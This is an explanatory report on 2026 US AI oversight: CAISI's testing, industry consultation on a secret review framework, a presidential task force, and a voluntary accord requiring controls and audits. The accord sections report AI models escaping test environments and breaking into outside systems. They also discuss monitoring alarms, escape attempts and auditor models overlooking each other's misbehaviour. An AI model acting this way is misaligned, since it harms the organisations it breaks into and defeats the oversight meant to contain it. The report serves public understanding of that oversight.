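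Both evaluations measured what a model can do when told to attack, but not whether an agent working on an innocent task would break into a computer system unasked, as OpenAI's models did with Hugging Face's in July. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. He said older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake along the way. CAISI published a draft guide in late 2026 on measuring "uplift", or how much more a person can do with an AI model than without one, and NIST is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027.

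### The halt in publishing

In June 2026, about a week after Trump signed the executive order, administration officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. White House officials had earlier told it to take down the announcement of the May agreements. People familiar with the matter described both instructions to the Wall Street Journal, whose article the Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

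The halt was incomplete, since NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 report on 17 July and the Kimi K3 report six days later. Officials may have lifted it temporarily, or they may never have objected to reports that rated Chinese models below American ones. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. CAISI has continued to issue general guidance, such as the October practices for handling incidents.

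NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* criticized CAISI for revealing little about how it evaluates models. That criticism is reasonable for unreleased American models but unfair to the GLM-5.2 report, which has pages of technical settings in its appendix. The public has some scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 only because CAISI needed to compare a Chinese model with them. The public cannot tell what CAISI warned either company about or how the company responded.

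### Who CAISI answers to

In April 2026, the White House asked CAISI director Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days. According to a Washington Post account in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, officials removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. It seems unlikely that officials hadn't already known where he had worked, but the Journal's sources also connected his removal with the dispute.

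His successor, Chris Fall, stepped down as CAISI director after three months. A Commerce Department official said the appointment had been temporary from the outset, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), which would make his short tenure less alarming. In July the acting director, Arvind Raman, was already looking at candidates for the permanent post, but in November the Associated Press found it still empty.

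CAISI officially reports to the director of NIST, and its careers page still listed that arrangement at the end of September. But the White House had been involved since around April, when Lutnick invited Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to manage the centre jointly with him, according to a Commerce official cited by CNA. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people still working there.

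The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISI. In a statement, it pointed to the new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his council of science advisers. It also said he would ensure continued American leadership.

The Associated Press reported no case of political staff changing a finding. But outsiders would struggle to notice one while the assessments of American models are unpublished, and an informal reporting line makes it harder for Congress to know whom to question. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a liberal legal institute, argued that officials should explain such important decisions publicly.

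The White House has taken a growing interest in CAISI's staff but has not always shown the same interest in the centre's views. According to the Journal, a June memorandum on national security left CAISI out of its section on AI threats. NDTV noticed that CAISI was also missing from the agencies named as participants in Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the June order set up a new group to do work CAISI was already doing.

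OpenAI has been one of CAISI's strongest defenders. It lobbied officials to preserve the centre's power and published a proposal to give it more resources. The company has a fairly obvious interest in protecting CAISI's role, since the likely alternative is review by security officials, who might be quicker to call a model too risky to release. But OpenAI may still be right to defend the centre, because CAISI's scientists have tested AI models for longer than almost anyone else in the government.

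CAISI's funding of $10 million a year is small for the work. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, put its needs at close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Kratsios told him at a hearing in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, also supported more funding in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*. At the end of September, all six teams on CAISI's careers page were listed as not hiring.

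More money would let CAISI test more models, and test them more thoroughly. Transformer's article expresses doubt that it would also bring the authority to coordinate the rest of the government. In the spring of 2026, the cyber defence agency CISA still did not have access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release, according to IFP, a think tank that wants a stronger CAISI. A bigger testing budget would not have solved that problem. It also would not settle what role government testers would have if companies come to rely on outside auditors, a question Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn raised with the Associated Press.

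### American testers first, British testers second

The British and American institutes tested o1 together in 2024. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The request came from Cairncross's office, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

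A senior American official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. Securing US systems first makes some sense for a model that can break into computers, because each additional copy or account gives thieves something else to steal. The claim that this was existing policy is more doubtful, since Bloomberg treated the request as a change of policy and the question of sharing models with allies had been open since May.

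Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee earlier in September that the institute had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to a set of American organisations. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. That doesn't contradict the American official, since US agencies could have tested GPT-6 Astra first.

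The order of testing matters because time before a launch is short. If the Americans take most of it, the British institute, which is much better funded than the American one, has less time to find problems, and the developer has less time to fix them. A company could refuse the White House's request, or refuse to work with either institute, but Anthropic appeared to be following the request.

In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models and working with the US government. The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the testing of a Google model did not show that Washington had dropped the request. Narayan said he was very confident that Britain would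 be able to test the newest models, but he also said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

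## How AI companies take part in writing federal safety policy

The companies whose models the government tests also help to decide how the testing works. They have four main ways of doing it: answering public requests for comment, negotiating over drafts in private, attending closed briefings, and advising the task force that Trump announced in October 2026. (Some companies also write bills for Congress, which is a separate matter.)

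| Channel | Who takes part | What they see | When | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for comment (AI Action Plan, 2025) | Anyone | Officials' questions, but no draft | Before officials write the policy | The comments themselves |
| Private negotiation (June order, August framework) | People whom officials choose | A draft, or a description of one | During the writing | None, apart from leaks |
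| Closed briefing (4 August 2026) | Invited companies | The text, but no copies to keep | After officials declare it complete | None, apart from leaks |
| Advice to the task force | Companies and public groups, chosen by officials | Not stated | Before its report in February 2027 | White House summaries of meetings |

### The AI Action Plan as a public consultation

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, and accepted comments until 15 March. Commenters had no draft to respond to, so they could only say what they wanted in the plan. Officials received more than 10,000 comments and later published them online.

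The comments are public, so anyone can compare what companies asked for with what they got. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* summarised two of the submissions. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to assess any powerful model quickly. It also wanted developers to be required to test their systems if evidence emerged of critical national security risks. Google preferred voluntary evaluations led by the Commerce Department and NIST, and it wanted federal law to displace state laws on frontier models. The July plan gave CAISI the job of working with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, but it did not include Anthropic's testing requirement.

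In their public requests, the two companies also disagreed about the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era limit on chip exports. Anthropic asked for a lower threshold for shipments that need no licence, while Google warned against "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies, according to Just Security. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would scrap the rule, which was far closer to what Google wanted. Google may have had little influence on that decision, since the chip industry and several foreign governments also disliked the rule.

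An open invitation to comment doesn't give everyone the same influence. Just before the plan came out, more than 90 labour, environmental and consumer groups published a rival "People's AI Action Plan". Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, who run the AI Now Institute, said that "Big Tech interests" had written the official one. They objected to whose comments had influenced the plan, which a public docket cannot show.

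### How officials and companies made the August framework

Officials did not ask for public comment on the August framework. Accounts of how they wrote it come from anonymous sources, some of whom appear to contradict each other.

In late April, before the June executive order, officials described their early plans to executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In May the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) advised the White House to select developers for review rather than individual models, because a system's abilities also depend on the software and computing power around the model. The order nevertheless covers individual models.

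David Sacks had more success. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited him with the 30-day limit and keeping the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, had also pushed for the clause that rules out a licensing requirement. That clause was already in the leaked May draft, so if the account is right, they must have won this point before Trump cancelled the first signing. On the morning of 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, industry sources still believed that negotiations were going on.

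By 1 July, the Financial Times was reporting advanced talks between the US government and AI companies on voluntary standards for releasing new models. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could use the models in the United States and abroad. An announcement was reportedly possible within a week, but officials took a month to finish.

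The companies had good reason to want written terms. OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Anthropic had just spent three weeks under export restrictions. Both had "chafed" at reviews they considered inconsistent, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*.

News reports contradict each other about the companies' role in the last few days. Axios reported on 3 August that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft before the deadline. CNN's *White House to meet with top AI companies* (Hadas Gold, 2026) said that major AI companies had worked closely with the White House on both the order and the framework. But on the morning of 4 August, Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the framework's details.

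Most likely, three companies commented on an earlier version and officials then finished the text without showing it to them again. CNN's report supports this. Its sources inside the companies didn't know how the framework would define a frontier model, whether it would cover open models, or which office would run the reviews. Someone who had read the final text would have known at least whether it covered open models. Officials may also have only described a draft aloud, or the reporters may have spoken to different people within the same companies.

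On this evidence, "consulted" describes the companies' role better than "co-wrote". Three companies got to criticise the policy before it was final, which counts as a weak form of co-review. None of the reports shows a company negotiating particular wording or officials changing a term because of a comment. Meta probably had an even smaller role, since Axios did not name it among the companies that commented.

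The companies finally saw the text at the White House on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies attended along with the four developers. Two days after the meeting, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies had agreed to the arrangement. It is hard to know how much their agreement meant, because some attendees complained to Mitchell that they got little guidance on how the framework would work. Semafor reported that officials told attendees they would keep the text private and planned a public event to promote it.

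The White House had already called the framework complete, so this meeting looks like a briefing. But Forlini described the text as a "current draft", and its defenders told Mitchell that it would keep changing. If it does, the companies at the meeting can comment on the next version after seeing this one. That would give them a much fuller review than they had in July, and people outside the meeting might not know about it.

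Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, but it also develops open models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is one of their best-known advocates. Huang met Trump, Lutnick and Bessent in the last week of July, days before the companies learned that the framework left out open models. Nvidia staff also took part in the August meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The timing suggests that Huang may have influenced the draft, but no report describes what he asked for or whether officials changed the draft after seeing him.

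### Outside the room

Officials generally left smaller and open-source AI companies out of the talks, according to Ashley Gold (2026) in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Independent researchers, state legislators and allied governments were also waiting to learn what the framework contained.

How much this hurts a company depends on how close it is to the frontier. A start-up with a modest model will probably never fall under the framework. A company about to catch up with the leaders needs to know how finished a model must be at submission and how long to allow before launch, and its larger competitors already know this. Stan (2026) made much the same complaint in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

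The exemption for open models could help their makers, who would have fewer hurdles before release. But Nolan reported that some of these makers fear it could hurt them, because customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

On 9 September, 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. These groups disagree about almost everything else in technology policy, so the letter is hard to dismiss as partisan.

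Their request was moderate. They asked to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, and accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could enable regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models, and that Congress needed the text because it was considering AI laws. Their claim that the framework includes the power to deny the public access to a model was less well supported. The June order gives officials no such power, although they have found other ways to delay a release.

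Others tried to get the text through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a request and told Mitchell that final agency decisions like this one are "textbook public records". The non-profit Protect Democracy asked on 7 August for the text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies, and sued on 1 September. According to its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), no agency had produced a record by then, and the Office of the National Cyber Director had said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. In the filing, Protect Democracy cites the fact that private companies were briefed as a sign that the framework is unclassified.

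Drafts are normally harder to get than final texts because the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold their internal deliberations. But in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that letters from outsiders pursuing their own interests do not count as internal, so the comments that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sent about the draft may be easier to obtain than an official's memo about them. The government could still argue that the comments contain trade secrets.

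### The Super Intelligence Force

The task force is the newest channel, and more is known about who belongs to it than about how it works. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His three vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson; Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defence secretary and the Treasury secretary as members.

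The reported charter also lists Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, whom the Hindustan Times called "external participants". This gives Sacks a formal place in the group that will recommend what to do next, a few months after he helped to stop one order and weaken another. Clayton said Sacks would lead a study of AI's risks, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

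At its first meeting, on 15 October, the group set up three committees: Michael's on reporting and response, Kupor's on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's on law enforcement. The charter calls for a report within 120 days on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. If the 120 days run from the first meeting, the report is due on 12 February 2027.

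Trump also put the task force in charge of the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. In its account of the first meeting, reported in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the White House promised to engage with developers, consumer groups, civil liberties advocates and law enforcement. Neither account mentions a public comment period or a commitment to publish what the group hears, and a consumer group that wants a meeting has no way to insist on one.

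Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would like to develop policy through dialogue with the industry. He has pointed to finance, where the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked out risk models with the companies they oversee. Kupor sounded more sceptical of the companies. In an interview covered by MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he said officials would not simply take the companies' word that they had tested their models.

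Companies will probably want to review Michael's policy next. His committee is developing a way for AI labs to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and the charter includes the question of whether the law should require such warnings. The companies can help with details such as how quickly an engineer can tell a real break-in from a false alarm, but they also have an obvious interest in defining incidents narrowly. There appear to be no public reports since October of officials sharing a new draft with companies. Members of the task force met the accord's signatories on 3 December, and the known result was a set of dates for carrying out promises the companies had already made.

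### What the law requires of such consultation

Two statutes govern much of the advice that federal officials take from outsiders, and neither reaches very far into these cases.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 established the notice-and-comment procedure for agency rules. It exempts military and foreign affairs functions, as well as matters relating to grants and contracts. An agency does not have to take comments on general statements of policy, interpretations of existing rules or its own procedures. It can also skip the comment period for "good cause", such as an emergency.

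The Administrative Procedure Act did not require Trump to consult anyone about the June order, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the act. The August framework is a closer case, since the Treasury, the NSA and CISA are agencies. But companies may ignore the framework's procedure, so it looks very much like a general statement of policy, which the act exempts from consultation. The NSA could probably also rely on the act's military exemption.

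A court might see it differently if officials treated the framework as compulsory. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington threw out guidance that the Environmental Protection Agency was using as a binding rule. An AI developer could make the same argument, but it would have to sue the officials who review its models, and those officials wouldn't let developers photograph the framework.

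The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to publish their general policies and rules of procedure in the Federal Register, and they may not use an unpublished one against a person who had no actual notice of its terms. So if the government calls the framework a general policy to avoid a comment period, it strengthens the case that it must publish the framework. To withhold it, officials would then need one of the act's exemptions, such as the one for classified information. The duty to publish could matter most to the developers that officials did not invite on 4 August, because those developers never had notice.

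The second statute is the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. It applies when the president or an agency sets up or uses a group to get advice, unless all the members are full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. The group must have a charter and members whose points of view are "fairly balanced". It must announce its meetings, normally hold them in public, and keep minutes.

The act exempts the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve. It also exempts committees of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence if the director decides that national security prevents them from complying. It does not name the NSA, although the NSA is an intelligence agency. The secretary of homeland security can exempt that department's committees under another law.

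Officials seldom need those exemptions, because the act covers advice from a group, not from individuals. Under the government's regulations, officials can meet with several executives at once and ask each for an opinion without creating an advisory committee. The appeals court held in 1993 that a committee must largely have an organised structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose. Three companies that comment separately on a draft don't meet that test. The briefing on 4 August doesn't either, since officials were mostly there to present a text.

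The act might apply if officials repeatedly convened the same companies and asked them for joint recommendations. But the companies could avoid the act by forming the group themselves. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the act did not cover a bar association committee that routinely advised the Justice Department on judges, because the government had neither created nor controlled the committee.

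The best precedent for the task force is Vice President Dick Cheney's 2001 energy group. Critics claimed that industry lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were members in practice. The appeals court ruled in 2005 that outsiders count as members only if they can vote on or veto the group's decisions. The term "external participants" suggests that Sacks and Rice can do neither. If they could, Clayton might try to use the intelligence exemption, though that would be hard to justify for a group that Trump set up and that consists mostly of officials from other departments.

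The task force commissioned the risk study, however, from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which has outside members and does come under the act. The council will therefore normally have to discuss the finished study in public. But smaller groups that prepare work for a committee can usually meet in private, so the public may still not see the drafting.

### Expertise, speed and capture

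Companies know things about their models that officials do not, and a short conversation with them can prevent a serious mistake. For example, one leaked term of the August framework said that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30-day review, according to Axios, which did not make clear whose employees these were. If the term applies to government staff, it is a sensible precaution against theft. But Nolan and Protect Democracy both thought that it might apply to the developer's own staff. In that case it could stop engineers from fixing a flaw that government testers had just found, a problem that a developer would notice on first reading.

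Speed is the other argument for consulting AI companies privately. The government finished its framework less than four months after the announcement of Mythos, while agency rules often take more than a year. By September, Anthropic was already offering Mythos 5.1 to selected organisations, so a rule written for the first Mythos could have been out of date before it took effect.

These are good reasons to show companies a draft, but poor reasons to show it only to them. Academics and independent testers also know how models fail, and they have no launch date to protect. A 30-day comment period would have been tight but possible within the 60 days Trump allowed. Officials could also have issued the framework first and taken comments afterwards, as agencies sometimes do in urgent cases. The need for speed doesn't explain why the text was still secret four months after they finished it.

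The main argument against co-review is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to put the interests of the industry it oversees ahead of the public's. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established companies often want to be regulated because the rules can keep competitors out. Smaller AI labs fear roughly the same thing. A review that only delays OpenAI by a few weeks could make a start-up lose its lead over a rival or its next round of investment.

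Research on other industries gives the worry some support. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments. It found that business commenters influenced the final rules but other commenters did not, and that businesses had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution. It found that before the agency published its proposals, industry had more than a hundred times as many recorded informal contacts with it as public interest groups did.

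The second result is more relevant here, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also commented at the early stage, when officials can still change a policy without anyone noticing. But both studies looked at rules that went through public comment, so an open procedure would have let researchers measure the companies' advantage but would not have removed it.

There is less research on AI itself. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen identified agenda-setting as a way for the industry to gain influence, and 13 mentioned advocacy. These informed opinions show what experts worry about more than how often the industry gains influence in these ways.

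Clayton's example from finance should also make him cautious. In 2004 the SEC started a voluntary programme that let the largest investment banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. By late September 2008 Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Bear Stearns had been sold, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies supervised by the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman closed the programme that month and said that voluntary regulation did not work. Economists still dispute how much the programme contributed to the crash, but few regard it as a model to copy.

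Still, the capture argument only partly fits the August framework. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares five companies' proposals and finds that they conflict. Anthropic wants a federal agency that can block a dangerous model, so a framework that satisfied it would not satisfy Meta, which rejects any review before release and warns that even a month's delay could lose the United States its lead.

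The government has not behaved like a captured regulator either. In June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an order that led it to suspend two models worldwide, according to Protect Democracy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that he expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy.

Neither point does much to address the disadvantage to companies that did not attend. Anthropic and Meta both benefit from knowing the rules before a smaller rival does, even if they disagree about almost everything else. Officials can also take a product off the market in ninety minutes, so companies have a strong reason to stay on good terms with them, and those invited to the White House can do so more easily.

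Carpenter and Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people diagnose capture too readily. By their standard, a critic should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry deliberately caused this shift. Nobody outside the talks can show this for the August framework, because they would need to compare the draft that the three companies saw with the final text. For the same reason, the White House cannot show that the companies' advice was harmless, though it could allow the comparison by releasing both versions with the secret benchmarks removed.

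## The September 2026 White House accord and its audit commitments

A company drafted the accord, whereas officials had drafted the August framework and let three companies comment on it. The idea came out of a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat together at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, in late September 2026, according to Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang of Nvidia about principles that the big AI companies could all accept, and circulated a draft before the executives had lunch with Trump on 29 September. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the accord's chief architect, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, but two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped to shape the wording.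 If so, the accord was also co-reviewed, with officials commenting on the companies' draft.

The accord's full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It has one page of text and one of signatures. It starts from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". According to the Associated Press report in Business Standard, *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Zuckerberg and Huang had taken a similar position in the industry's debate over AI risk, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for the leading companies to slow down. The accord contains no promise to slow down, delay a launch or stop training a model.

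### The four layers

Each company commits to "four layers of controls and audits", which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes almost in full. Suppose, for example, that a company tests a model's hacking skills in a closed network and has installed software that sounds an alarm if the model tries to reach the internet.

The first layer consists of internal controls, including the alarm. Companies promise to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models during training and deployment, meaning what the models can do and how far they behave as their developers want. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats only as examples. Its promise about hacking is stronger, because the controls must "ensure" that models do not get into technical systems in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'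 Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that this clause follows incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from a test environment, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. For biological and chemical threats, companies only have to monitor their models, and the accord sets no level of capability at which they must do more.

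An AI company's internal controls can stop a launch. The day before the signing, OpenAI said it was holding back its Astra 6.1 model because the model fell short of safety standards in internal tests, Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported.

But an alarm is useless if an engineer has switched it off or nobody has connected it to the newest test network. Each company must therefore also "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems. The team might try to smuggle a message out of the closed network to see whether the alarm sounds. It would also check how people respond to alarms, which could be a large job. Axios had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI alone were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

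The people on this team work for the company and may share its assumptions. They might test only the escape routes their colleagues had thought of, or hesitate to report a flaw a few days before a launch. An outsider has less reason to hesitate, so the accord adds an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". An evaluator usually tests a model, while an auditor examines a company's procedures and records and checks its claims. A company can choose either, though the task the accord describes is mostly an auditor's.

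Even if the control staff and auditors do their jobs well, the chief executive could ignore them. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, the staff who run the controls and both the internal and external auditors report to an "independent committee of the board of directors", which must make sure that the company fixes the problems they find. Directors can overrule managers who want to launch on time, but the accord does not give the committee a veto over launches, and some directors may not feel independent. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes, so he could replace directors who defied him.

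### Who signed and who did not

Six executives signed along with Trump:

- Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google
- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic
- Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta
- Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI
- Elon Musk, for xAI
- Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia

Several other guests at the lunch did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir.

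None of their companies appears to have explained publicly why it did not sign. AMD and Palantir may have thought that promises about training frontier models had little to do with them, though Nvidia, also a chipmaker, signed. Microsoft's and Amazon's decisions are harder to explain, because both companies train large models of their own. Microsoft had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, so it presumably has no general objection to outside scrutiny. Zuckerberg wrote afterwards that "the leaders of every major American lab" had made the commitment, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), so he may not consider Microsoft and Amazon major labs.

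### Standards meetings and a possible law

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices". The accord does not specify how often they will meet, whether outsiders can attend or whether the companies will publish their decisions. These meetings could be important because auditors need standards to audit against, and nobody else is responsible for setting them.

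The accord includes this sentence near the end: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws ..." Trump signed the accord on the same day that he promised not to support calls for "guardrails" on AI. Truthout's *Trump Rejects AI Regulation as Tech CEOs Sign Voluntary “Self-Policing” Accord* (2026) treats this as a contradiction. The contradiction is mild, because "may make sense" commits nobody to back a bill, and "these steps" are controls and audits that companies run themselves, which are very different from government approval of each model.

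The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* suggests that the accord may matter more as a model for regulation than as regulation. Congress could require the four layers by statute and let a regulator set minimum standards for the auditors, leaving companies and auditors to work out much of the technical detail. Companies that had signed the accord would find it awkward to call such a law unworkable.

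### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates. The companies accepted dates at a meeting with members of the task force on 3 December, and the White House published them that evening.

| Deadline | What each company is to do | How firm the promise is |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Agreed |
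| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | "Committed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

The promises in the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026) differ in strength. The companies "committed to having in place minimum internal standards", but each only "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet". A company whose committee first met in March would therefore not have broken its promise. The weaker wording about board committees is surprising, because holding a meeting is probably easier than writing safety standards. Some companies may not yet have had a suitable committee, or enough independent directors to fill one.

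The deadlines also come in an odd order, because companies are to hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards for an auditor to check. The auditors could help to write those standards, but then they would be judging their own work, which American rules forbid financial auditors from doing. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. If the board committees do meet by the end of January, they will probably have no completed audit to discuss.

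The auditor's job also seems to have changed. In September the auditor was to assess whether a company's controls worked. In December the companies agreed to hire one "to monitor model safety", which taken literally is a bigger, continuous job. The difference may just be loose wording in a press statement, but an auditor would want to clarify what the job covers before signing a contract.

### What the accord leaves open

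A short promise to "partner with" an auditor leaves out much of what the rules for financial audits cover. An American company with publicly traded shares must have outside accountants audit its accounts every year. At larger companies, the accountants also give an opinion on internal controls over financial reporting, work that closely resembles the audits in the accord. Many of the current rules followed the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit in the previous year and $27 million from other work for Enron, so it risked losing a lot of income if it upset its client.

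The accord does not specify who chooses or pays the AI auditor. In practice the company will do both, and managers who dislike a strict auditor could look for a more lenient one. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but in 2002 Congress moved the hiring from managers to a committee of independent directors. Congress also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required the lead partner on an audit to be replaced after five years. The accord's board committee could hire the AI auditor in the same way, but its stated role is only to oversee and receive reports.

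Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more relaxed about companies choosing their own auditors. He worries more that the accord leaves the government's role unclear. Letting companies choose has some merit, since few organisations know how to audit a frontier developer and officials might pick one for political reasons. But it needs safeguards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors disclose their financial ties to the companies, that all companies use the same terms of engagement, and that there be a waiting period for people moving between a developer and its auditor. They also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies.

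An auditor with no financial ties to a company may still depend on it for tools. Someone auditing Anthropic might use Claude to read through a million log entries, and if Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of misbehaviour in other Claude models, the audit will tend to overlook it too. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites evidence that models prefer their own outputs, and argues for grading an auditor's independence instead of simply declaring it. For example, an AI agent that audits a company while running on that company's servers is less independent than the person who sent it.

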